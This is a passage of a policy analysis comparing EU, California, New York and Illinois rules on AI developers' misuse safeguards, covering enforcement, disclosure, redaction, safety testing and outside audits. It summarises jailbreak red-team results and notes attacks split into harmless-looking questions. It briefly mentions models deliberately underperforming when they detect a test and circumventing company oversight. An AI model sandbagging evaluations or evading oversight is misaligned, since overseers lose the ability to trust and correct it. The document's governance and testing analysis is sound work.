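The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The new regulation applies this limit from Article 99(3) of the AI Act without changing the amount. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm that earns €2 million a year from an app for undressing people in photographs could be fined no more than €140,000. This is a modest sum for the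 kind of business that prompted the ban, but authorities can also order such a product off the market.

The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company built both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions, and when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases.

### What an enforcer has to prove

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | EU ban |
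|---|---|---|---|
| What the enforcer must prove | The developer took too little care over safeguards, or released a model despite an unreasonable risk | Safeguards were not appropriate, or deployment created an unreasonable risk | The system was intended for the prohibited output, or makes it foreseeable and reproducible without adequate safeguards |
| Who must prove it | California's Attorney General, in court | New York's Attorney General, in court | The AI Office or a national authority |
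| Action before harm | Injunction; penalty only if there is an imminent threat | Injunction and penalty | Orders and fines |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | Replaced in March 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

All three texts allow action before anyone is hurt, but the evidence for it differs greatly. Under the EU ban, the prohibited output is the harm, or very close to it, so an inspector can learn a good deal from a few hundred test prompts.

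Under either American bill, an Attorney General who sued before an attack would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable. The state's expert might estimate a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that a model enables an attack killing 10,000 people, while the developer's expert puts it at 1 in 100,000. The expected toll is ten deaths a year on the state's estimate and one death every ten years on the developer's. Laboratory tests could narrow the gap by measuring how much the model helps a novice, but they could not show how many people would attempt such an attack, and there are no past attacks of this kind to count.

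In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, so uncertainty about catastrophic risk would have helped the developer. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory is supposed to resolve that uncertainty before release, because it may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable.

An Attorney General would have much stronger evidence after an attack, including the conversations in which the model helped, but it is better to discover a weak safeguard before one. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the bill's veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly".

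### Whether anyone can say in advance what is enough

The main argument against outcome rules is that a company can't comply with a standard nobody can state. Hochul's objection is a version of this argument. The technical evidence gives it some support, since developers lack reliable ways to measure how well refusal training works, and skilled attackers still get past it.

Yet courts apply standards like "reasonable care" to doctors, builders and drivers without a numerical threshold. They compare what the defendant did with what a careful person in the same position would have done. SB 1047's comparison with similar developers worked this way, and so did New York's condition about alternative designs. Under either provision, a court would have asked whether a better safeguard was available and why the developer didn't use it, without having to decide how much safety is enough in the abstract.

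This answer has two limits. Courts worked out the standard of care for drivers through thousands of accidents and lawsuits, but they will hopefully never have thousands of biological attacks to learn from. They would have to rely on industry practice and official guidance, which SB 1047 would have required developers to consider. Comparing a developer with its competitors also fails if all of their safeguards are weak. If every large developer used refusals alone, Lowell's safeguards would look normal.

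The EU ban takes another approach by naming the forbidden output. A legislature could, for example, prohibit a model from reproducibly giving a complete production method for any nerve agent on a list, and an inspector could test whether it does. But dangerous chemistry is harder to recognise than an intimate image, because the danger of a technical answer depends on what else the user knows and can do. A list of forbidden answers could also help attackers if it became public. And someone who splits a project into harmless-looking questions, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with their attack, might never trigger the rule. A ban on named outputs would probably cover the most obvious failures but miss many others.

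The main argument for outcome rules is that without them, a developer can comply with weak safeguards. Of the three invented developers, Marsh broke its own promise to run filters and would face legal trouble under either SB 53 or SB 1047. Quill complies with SB 53 because it published its reason for dropping the filters. Under SB 1047, that published reason could have been the best evidence against it, since it shows that Quill had a stronger safeguard and gave it up for speed. Quill could have replied that the filters did little good or blocked too many honest researchers, and a court would have had to hear evidence on both claims. Lowell's position under SB 1047 would have depended on what other companies were doing.

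So an outcome rule would have created legal risk for two companies that SB 53 leaves alone. A developer that fears liability for known risks may also avoid looking for them or record less of what it finds. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring tests and records and by counting the rigour of the developer's investigation in the developer's favour. It is impossible to say how well this would have worked.

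Uncertainty about what is enough is a good reason not to write a number into the law. It is a weaker reason to have no duty at all, because a general duty would still cover a company like Quill, which had a better safeguard ready to use. Such a duty would probably add little for a company that uses the same imperfect safeguards as everyone else, until regulators or courts had better evidence of what those safeguards can do.

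## What developers must publish or report about their safeguards

Regulators and courts can judge a safeguard only if they know what it is and how well it performs, and the developer holds most of that information. Signatories to the EU's Code must give the AI Office a full account of their safeguards but may only have to publish a short summary. In California and New York, large frontier developers must publish documents about each new model, but officials receive no more detail about misuse safeguards than the public can read on the developer's website.

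The table leaves out incident reports, which follow separate rules.

| | EU, for signatories | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where publication is necessary | The framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same documents, with a framework written "in detail" |
| What officials see | The full framework and Model Report | The public documents, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The same as in California, though the new office may require more by rule |
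| What a developer may withhold from the public | Details that would weaken a safeguard, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | The same as in California |

### The Model Report

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.2 in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires the report to contain a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relies on an output filter might write that its justification would fail if somebody published a universal jailbreak for that filter. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report.

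Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe all the safety mitigations it has implemented, how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The signatory must therefore argue in writing that its safeguards are "sufficiently robust". The limitations might include a filter that catches fewer dangerous requests in rarely used languages, or one that can't recognise a project split into harmless-looking questions.

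The report must also compare the risk when mitigations are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The AI Office can see from this comparison how heavily the developer relies on its safeguards. If they lower the risk from "critical" to "moderate", a single jailbreak could undo the case for release, but it matters much less if the risk is "moderate" even without them.

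The signatory must include all test results that help explain the risks, and must describe how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents a developer from choosing its most flattering examples, and the samples let officials see whether the test questions resembled real attacks.

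Five samples are too few to show how often a safeguard fails, though. If a filter misses 10 percent of the attacks in a test, five random samples have only about a 41 percent chance of including a miss. If it misses 1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. It would need about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a miss at the 1 percent rate.

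To help officials understand the safeguards, a signatory must also list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions and supply the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Its report must describe how safeguards differ between versions of the model, including any version with fewer filters for vetted biologists.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. It can also ask for a more detailed description of the safeguards, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what signatories send, so researchers and journalists can't expect to read it.

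If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report without delay, but that report need not contain the description of safeguards and test results under Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees that information. The interim report must still justify the release, which a developer could hardly do without mentioning its main safeguards.

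A developer that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to submit a Model Report. Article 53 of the AI Act still requires it to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and to provide this on request, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

### What signatories must publish

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory removes whatever would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. One sentence stating that the developer filters inputs and outputs for biological risks might be enough to describe that safeguard.

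Measure 10.2 is better read as normally requiring a signatory to publish something when it releases its most capable model. A developer could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. But the measure separately exempts models that are similarly safe or safer than a reference model, and that exemption would have little purpose if developers seldom had to publish anyway. Publishing a summary also helps to assess risks, because outside researchers can use it to find ones the developer missed.

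An outsider can't tell whether a missing summary is a breach, because the Code does not require a signatory to announce that it judged publication unnecessary. The signatory must record key decisions of this sort, but only for the AI Office.

### California's transparency report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the act as the California Legislature passed it, the report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of four more matters:

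- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their frameworks
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps that they took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model

None of these items mentions safeguards. A restriction on use, such as a ban on weapons research in the terms of service, prohibits certain uses but doesn't prevent them. A risk assessment might discuss safeguards, but the act doesn't require this.

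The fourth item is the main one that covers safeguards. If a developer's framework requires an output filter for a model that crosses a certain threshold, the developer must summarise its use of the filter as a step taken to fulfil the framework. If the framework mentions no filter, the developer need not report whether it has one. A company with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with and less to disclose about each model.

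In the invented examples, Lowell would report that it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and reviewed the refusals before release. It would have to say how often the refusals failed only if its assessment had measured this and the summary of results included it. Quill would not have to mention filters, because it had removed them from its framework.

Marsh is in a more awkward position because its framework promises filters. A reader who finds no mention of them in its transparency report has a reason to ask questions. The omission proves little by itself, since SB 53 requires only a summary and Marsh could say that it didn't list every step. But comparing the framework with the report is the main check the act gives outsiders, and it works better when both documents are specific.

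The report also describes the model as it was at release. A filter is usually a separate program, so a developer that loosened one a month later could argue that it had not substantially modified the model and did not have to issue a new report. The developer would violate the act if its framework had promised the stricter filter, but outsiders would have no new document from which to find out.

Developers may put the required information in a longer document, such as a system card. The act encourages but expressly does not require them to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

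### Redactions in the state documents

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

"Necessary" is a fairly strict standard, but the act sets up no procedure for checking whether a redaction meets it. No official reviews redactions before publication, and the act doesn't require the developer to send anyone the full text. The Attorney General could challenge an excessive redaction as a failure to publish a compliant document, but would first have to suspect that the hidden passage didn't qualify for redaction.

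The redaction rule also doesn't apply to details a developer leaves out when drafting. A developer that writes only "we use several layers of protection" in a summary has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out. It would have to justify blacking out half of a full paragraph about its filters, so the easiest way to avoid the rule is to write less.

New York's final text, published by the State Senate, requires the same contents in the transparency report as California's law and has the same redaction rule. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle mitigations in the framework, not in the transparency report. This could still affect the report, because a more specific framework would give developers more steps to summarise.

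### Confidential summaries of internal use

In California, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These summaries are the only routine risk reports that California officials receive in confidence.

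These summaries mainly concern the risks of internal use rather than safeguards against misuse by the public. SB 53 specifically mentions the risk that a model will circumvent the company's oversight. Misuse would be relevant if, for example, an employee could use a version without filters to plan an attack.

The office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature exempted the summaries from California's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

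New York requires the same summaries but gives its officials more control over them. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may also pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. California's clause on sharing reports covers incidents and employee complaints but doesn't mention these summaries. According to PYMNTS, the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings.

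Confidential summaries can be wrong, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders can hardly confirm them without access to the internal models and the systems around them. The paper considers the incentives to mislead weak, and suggests that developers could base public reports on the confidential ones, with sensitive parts redacted. Employees and outside researchers could then at least compare the company's account with what they already knew.

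### How specific the published documents are

The most useful comparisons of developers' documents date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they describe companies' practices before the law applied. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed recent documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found large differences in scope and depth.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, covering attack testing by several outside organisations, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity stress tests and protections outside the model. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks, and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, which are close to the subject of Measure 5.1 of the Code. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on safety evaluations and severe risks, alongside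 training data, architecture and sustainability.

Meta's documentation for Llama 4, an open-weight model, covered safeguards, critical risks and the model's behaviour under fine-tuning, which can undo its refusals.

A long section on safety may still contain little that anyone can check. Consider three statements that a developer might publish about biological misuse:

- "We apply appropriate safeguards." Almost nothing could show this to be false.
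- "An output filter runs on all biology requests." An outsider with an account could test this to some extent, by sending requests that the filter ought to block.
- "Skilled testers found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours." This is precise, but only someone with the developer's records could confirm it.

A document would be easiest to check if it included both the second kind of statement, which lets outsiders test the safeguard, and the third kind, which lets regulators ask for the evidence. The ban on materially false statements would apply to both.

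The Midas Project could make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex without inside access because OpenAI's framework tied particular safeguards to a risk level that OpenAI publicly applied to the model. If OpenAI had promised only "suitable measures" in the framework, the group would have had nothing to compare with the release.

Readers may also struggle to tell which document to check. For example, they could mistake the promises in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for the binding ones in the company's separate framework for SB 53.

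### Studies that grade the documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation on AI risk management, scored the commitments in 12 developers' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI practice and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a quotation and their reasoning for each score.

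Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk treatment, the part that includes misuse safeguards, was 21 percent. The study also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, both overall and on risk treatment. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another.

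Much of the gap came from wording. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Companies tended to promise to develop mitigations rather than specify them in advance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept.

The study's benchmark calls for two measurable thresholds instead, one for danger and one for whether the safeguard works. For example, a framework might commit the company to blocking a stated share of skilled attacks with its filters before release, once novices can complete a given laboratory task with the model's help. An outsider could then see what the company had promised, and a regulator could ask for the test results.

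Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are based on written commitments, which may differ from practice, and that the scores measure whether commitments exist more than how good they are. Scoring also involves judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors, and it is much more demanding than SB 53. A low score is therefore not evidence of a violation, and a company with good filters but a short framework would score badly.

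The study does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders often can't tell from these frameworks whether a company has met its commitments. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The states' 30-day rule partly addresses this, as does the Code's requirement that signatories attach a changelog to every framework update.

Model cards, the shorter documents that usually accompany individual models, have a similar weakness. *AI Transparency Atlas* checked which subjects appeared in 100 of them. More than 90 percent contained the technical categories, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Because the paper counted any mention of a subject, its figures probably overstate how many cards contain something a reader could test.

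Open-weight models present the greatest difficulty. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of model cards often consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful content. They often omit how the developer tested the model, which failures it observed and which attacks defeat the safeguards. Companies that build on a downloaded model need this information most because they have to decide which filters to add. The paper also warns that when a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, users often can't tell whether its refusals came from the other model.

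### What secrecy protects

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some information about their safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which publishing information makes accountability and trust possible but can also help people who want to cause harm.

The case for secrecy is strong for details that would save an attacker work, such as an unpatched jailbreak, the exact rules that trigger a filter, and the patterns that account monitoring detects. An attacker who knew those patterns could avoid them. The random samples in a Model Report may also need protection because they could contain dangerous answers. If the test questions became public, a later model might also learn them in training, which would make the test meaningless.

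The case for keeping a safeguard's existence and general performance secret is much weaker. An attacker with an ordinary account can discover an input filter in minutes by triggering it. Knowing that testers spent 2,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak doesn't help anyone find one. A published failure rate could direct attackers to the company with the weakest filters, but a developer could fix the worst weaknesses before publishing it.

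Withholding this information makes outside checking much harder. If every company reports "extensive testing", customers and legislators can't tell a thorough test from a brief one. The harm is greater in California than in the EU because the EU's AI Office can read what a signatory leaves out of its public summary, while in California the missing part may not reach any official unless the Attorney General investigates.

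Outside assessors can reduce the conflict by reading confidential material and publishing their conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, the research organisation METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could publish without the companies' approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Stricter disclosure could also make companies less willing to take part in such voluntary assessments.

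A law could require developers to publish the kinds of safeguards they use, how long testers attacked them, how skilled the testers were and how often they succeeded. It could also require developers to send the successful prompts to a regulator in confidence. New York's office could probably adopt such a rule under section 1429, but SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

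## Testing and outside audits of safeguards

A developer's statement that skilled testers found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours is only as reliable as the test behind it. The EU's Code sets standards for such tests and usually requires someone outside the company to take part. California and New York set no standards and let large frontier developers rely entirely on their own staff. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will mainly check whether a developer followed its framework.

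### What the Code accepts as evidence

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" but doesn't specify how a signatory should show that they are. Appendix 3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues partly addresses this by setting rules for the model evaluations that a signatory must run before release.

Under Appendix 3.3, the evaluations must assess how effective safeguards are, including against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The more the signatory's judgement of the risk depends on particular safeguards, the broader and deeper the tests must be. For example, if a model gives a novice no useful help with a pathogen even after testers remove its refusals and filters, a short test of the filters would do, because the case for releasing the model doesn't depend on them. If another model becomes dangerous without its output filter, the case for release depends entirely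 on that filter, so the developer would need to test it with many kinds of request in many languages and give skilled attackers plenty of time.

The tests must also take into account whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone is getting around it or has done so before, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A signatory that knows of a jailbreak circulating online must therefore take it into account even if its own testers didn't find it.

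Appendix 3.2 bases the skill required of testers on that of the misusers in the signatory's own risk scenarios, so leaving out a well-funded criminal group would lower the skill required. The appendix limits this effect by also requiring testing techniques that are at least state of the art. Testers must also give the model the tools it is likely to have when deployed, such as a web browser, and must minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

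The Code requires all evaluations to be rigorous, which means they must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For example, a company might train a filter on 200 known jailbreaks, test it on the same 200 and report that it blocked them all. That result would lack internal validity, since the glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show internal validity. For external validity, the company might document how its test conditions differ from real use. For reproducibility, it could give the AI Office its test data and code.

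Under Appendix 3.4, members of a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. They could show this through a PhD, the development of a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also needs information such as the system prompt and past test results, enough computing power, and engineering support.

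The evaluation team must also have enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. This period includes designing the tests, fixing errors and analysing the results, so the team may spend much less than four weeks attacking the safeguard.

These rules apply to the full assessment before release and to later full reassessments, but not to the lighter checks, such as automated tests, that a signatory runs in between. Appendix 3 can be used to show that a test was too weak to support a developer's claim, but it does not set a pass mark. The developer's own criteria still determine whether the result of an adequate test is good enough.

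### When the Code requires outside testers

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. Under the glossary's definition, independent evaluators do not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and the signatory does not control their conclusions. Evaluators must also know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

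Appendix 3.5 contains two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory also must not foresee the model causing harm in a materially different way, or know of any difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a version with a looser filter might not. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessors should rarely qualify.

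The reference model does not need to have had an outside test either. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the signatory knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory may then proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify what pay or working conditions the signatory must offer. A company could offer evaluators one week for work that takes a month and truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied, although the AI Office might well doubt that its search was serious.

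Appendix 3.5 does not make clear enough whether outside tests must cover safeguards as well as dangerous abilities. It calls for outside evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the rule on testing safeguards. On a plain reading, someone outside the company must attack the filters if the case for release depends on them. A signatory could argue that the appendix describes its evaluations as a whole, and that its own staff may test the filters while outsiders measure what the model can do. The plain reading is better, because the exception for a failed search for outside evaluators treats missing outside tests as a source of uncertainty, and that uncertainty is greatest for the safeguard the release decision depends on.

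The signatory must include any available report from the outside evaluators in its Model Report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The signatory must also explain why it chose them and whether their input affected the decision to release. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why an exception applied. It may let the evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they received. The Code does not require a signatory to follow the evaluators' advice, but one that released a model against it would have to record that in writing.

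Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also uses these appendices as a benchmark for the testing of eight developers' models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 4. The eight developers include Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which haven't signed the Code. The AI Act itself doesn't expressly require them to use outside testers.

### Access for evaluators after release

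Measure 3.5 of the Code extends outside testing past a model's release because a jailbreak may take months to appear. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both where they exist. Comparing the two versions lets evaluators measure the effect of the safeguards. The duty does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

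Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They may not train their models on the evaluators' test material without permission. Such training could teach a model to pass a particular test without making it any safer.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. For example, if an approved researcher reports that a filter misses dangerous requests in a rarely used language, the developer may not sue her or close her account. To keep this protection, she must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use her findings as a threat. She must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless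 a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

This protection covers only the independent evaluators the Code describes, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary customer who happens to find a jailbreak and posts about it. The Code sets no number for "adequate". Because the Code creates no legal duties of its own, a researcher who lost her account could complain to the AI Office but probably couldn't enforce Measure 3.5 in court.

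California's SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, and New York's RAISE Act give outside testers no comparable role. They only require large frontier developers to describe their approach to third parties and the extent of any third-party involvement. A developer could write "No third party was involved" in its transparency report, if that were true and its framework had not promised otherwise. Neither act defines a third party, so a consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer could count as one.

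### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois requires outside audits of large frontier developers, which neither California nor New York does, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer as California's SB 53, and imposes almost the same framework duty. It also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

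The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section of the act that contains the framework duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise describes it as an audit of the act's framework requirements. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and published a framework on the ten required matters, whether it followed that framework, and whether its transparency reports were complete. The section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk and limits redactions, so the auditor should also check compliance with those rules. That could be valuable because the auditor is entitled to see the unredacted documents, whereas no official in California routinely sees such documents.

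A framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model. The auditor can check that the developer carried out this review and followed its own method, but the section does not require safeguards to be adequate, so the auditor has no adequacy requirement to check.

Of the three invented developers, Marsh promised filters and shipped without them. An auditor would almost certainly catch this by comparing its framework with its engineering records, while people who saw only the published documents might never be sure that it had broken its promise. Quill would pass an audit because it dropped its filters openly and in the right order. Lowell would also pass, even though its refusals failed within a day, because it had promised only to train the refusals and review them.

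If Lowell's framework had instead promised that no model would ship until skilled testers had failed to break it in 500 hours, the auditor would have to ask for the test records. The audit is as demanding as the developer's promises, which gives developers another reason to keep them vague. But the report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, where an auditor could say that a framework was too vague to guide anyone's work.

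Several features of the act limit what the auditor can discover. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't mention access to the model, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on testing a filter by attacking it or only on reading about it. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The standard is whether the developer "substantially complied", which leaves room for small lapses. Because audits are annual, Marsh's missing filter could have gone unnoticed by the auditor for most of a year.

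The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it under the act.

### California's new laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

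The first, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would seem to qualify.

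The auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and protocols, as far as they fall within the audit's scope. For each deficiency, the report must describe measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate. The auditor must also disclose the audit's limitations, including anything the auditor could not see. This is a sensible requirement for safeguards, since a report is much more useful if readers can tell what was not tested, such as a filter. But the report goes to the company that paid for it, and the act does not require publication.

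The second law, SB 813, requires the same agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. For example, if Lowell had a favourable audit and was sued by the victim of a weapon its model helped build, the court would weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

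Earlier versions of the bill came much closer to auditing whether safeguards were adequate. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models under plans ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" and withdrawn certification from models that fell short. In an injury lawsuit, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law includes neither the certification scheme nor the advanced standard.

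Dropping the presumption was probably wise. There is no agreed test of a good safeguard, and private certifiers would have competed for customers while deciding how much legal protection those customers received. The drawback is that California now regulates who may audit but doesn't require a developer's safeguards to satisfy an auditor.

| | The Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 |
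|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider be involved? | Yes, before and after release, with exceptions | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| What the outsider examines | The model's abilities and, on the better reading, its safeguards | Whatever the developer chooses | Whether the developer complied with the act and its own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Does the outsider judge adequacy? | It supplies evidence, and the developer decides | Only if the developer asks | No | Not required |
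| Who sees the findings? | The AI Office, where a report is available | The public learns only the extent of involvement | The public and officials, with redactions | The audited company |

The Code requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, checking both whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the company has followed it. It doesn't require an outside audit of compliance like the one in Illinois, which covers only whether the company has followed its framework.

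### Results of outside tests in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have already tested the misuse safeguards of several leading developers, mostly by agreement and not because a law required it.

Anthropic ran two public tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. The first was a bug bounty, with results published in early 2025, that offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused so many harmless requests that it would have been hard to sell.

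In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version of the guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants in both tests could only use the guarded model as a customer would, without the internal access that Appendix 3.4 of the Code envisages.

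The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had much deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had been testing the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and its internal safety policies. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI said it used to repair and retrain parts of the system. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own safeguards.

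The institute has also published findings on models from several companies, without naming the models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen steeply. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

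### What a test can prove to a regulator

A successful attack is especially strong evidence for a regulator because the AI Office can repeat it, see the dangerous answer and send the record to the developer. It doesn't prove a breach by itself, because the Code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust, not perfect. A method that works on every question is stronger evidence than one leaked answer, and either matters less if the developer's account monitoring would have caught the attacker within minutes. But a developer's claim to the AI Office that its filter keeps the risk acceptable becomes much harder to defend if a tester with the skills described in the developer's own scenarios defeats the filter in an afternoon.

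A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose that each hour of skilled effort has the same small chance of success. If testers find nothing in *N* hours, the success rate is below about 3/*N* per hour, with 95 percent confidence. For Anthropic's first test, with 3,000 hours, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours. For a team of five that attacks full-time for 20 business days, or 800 hours, it is about one per 270 hours. If 10,000 people then each spent an hour attacking the released model, a rate just under that second limit would still allow around 37 successes.

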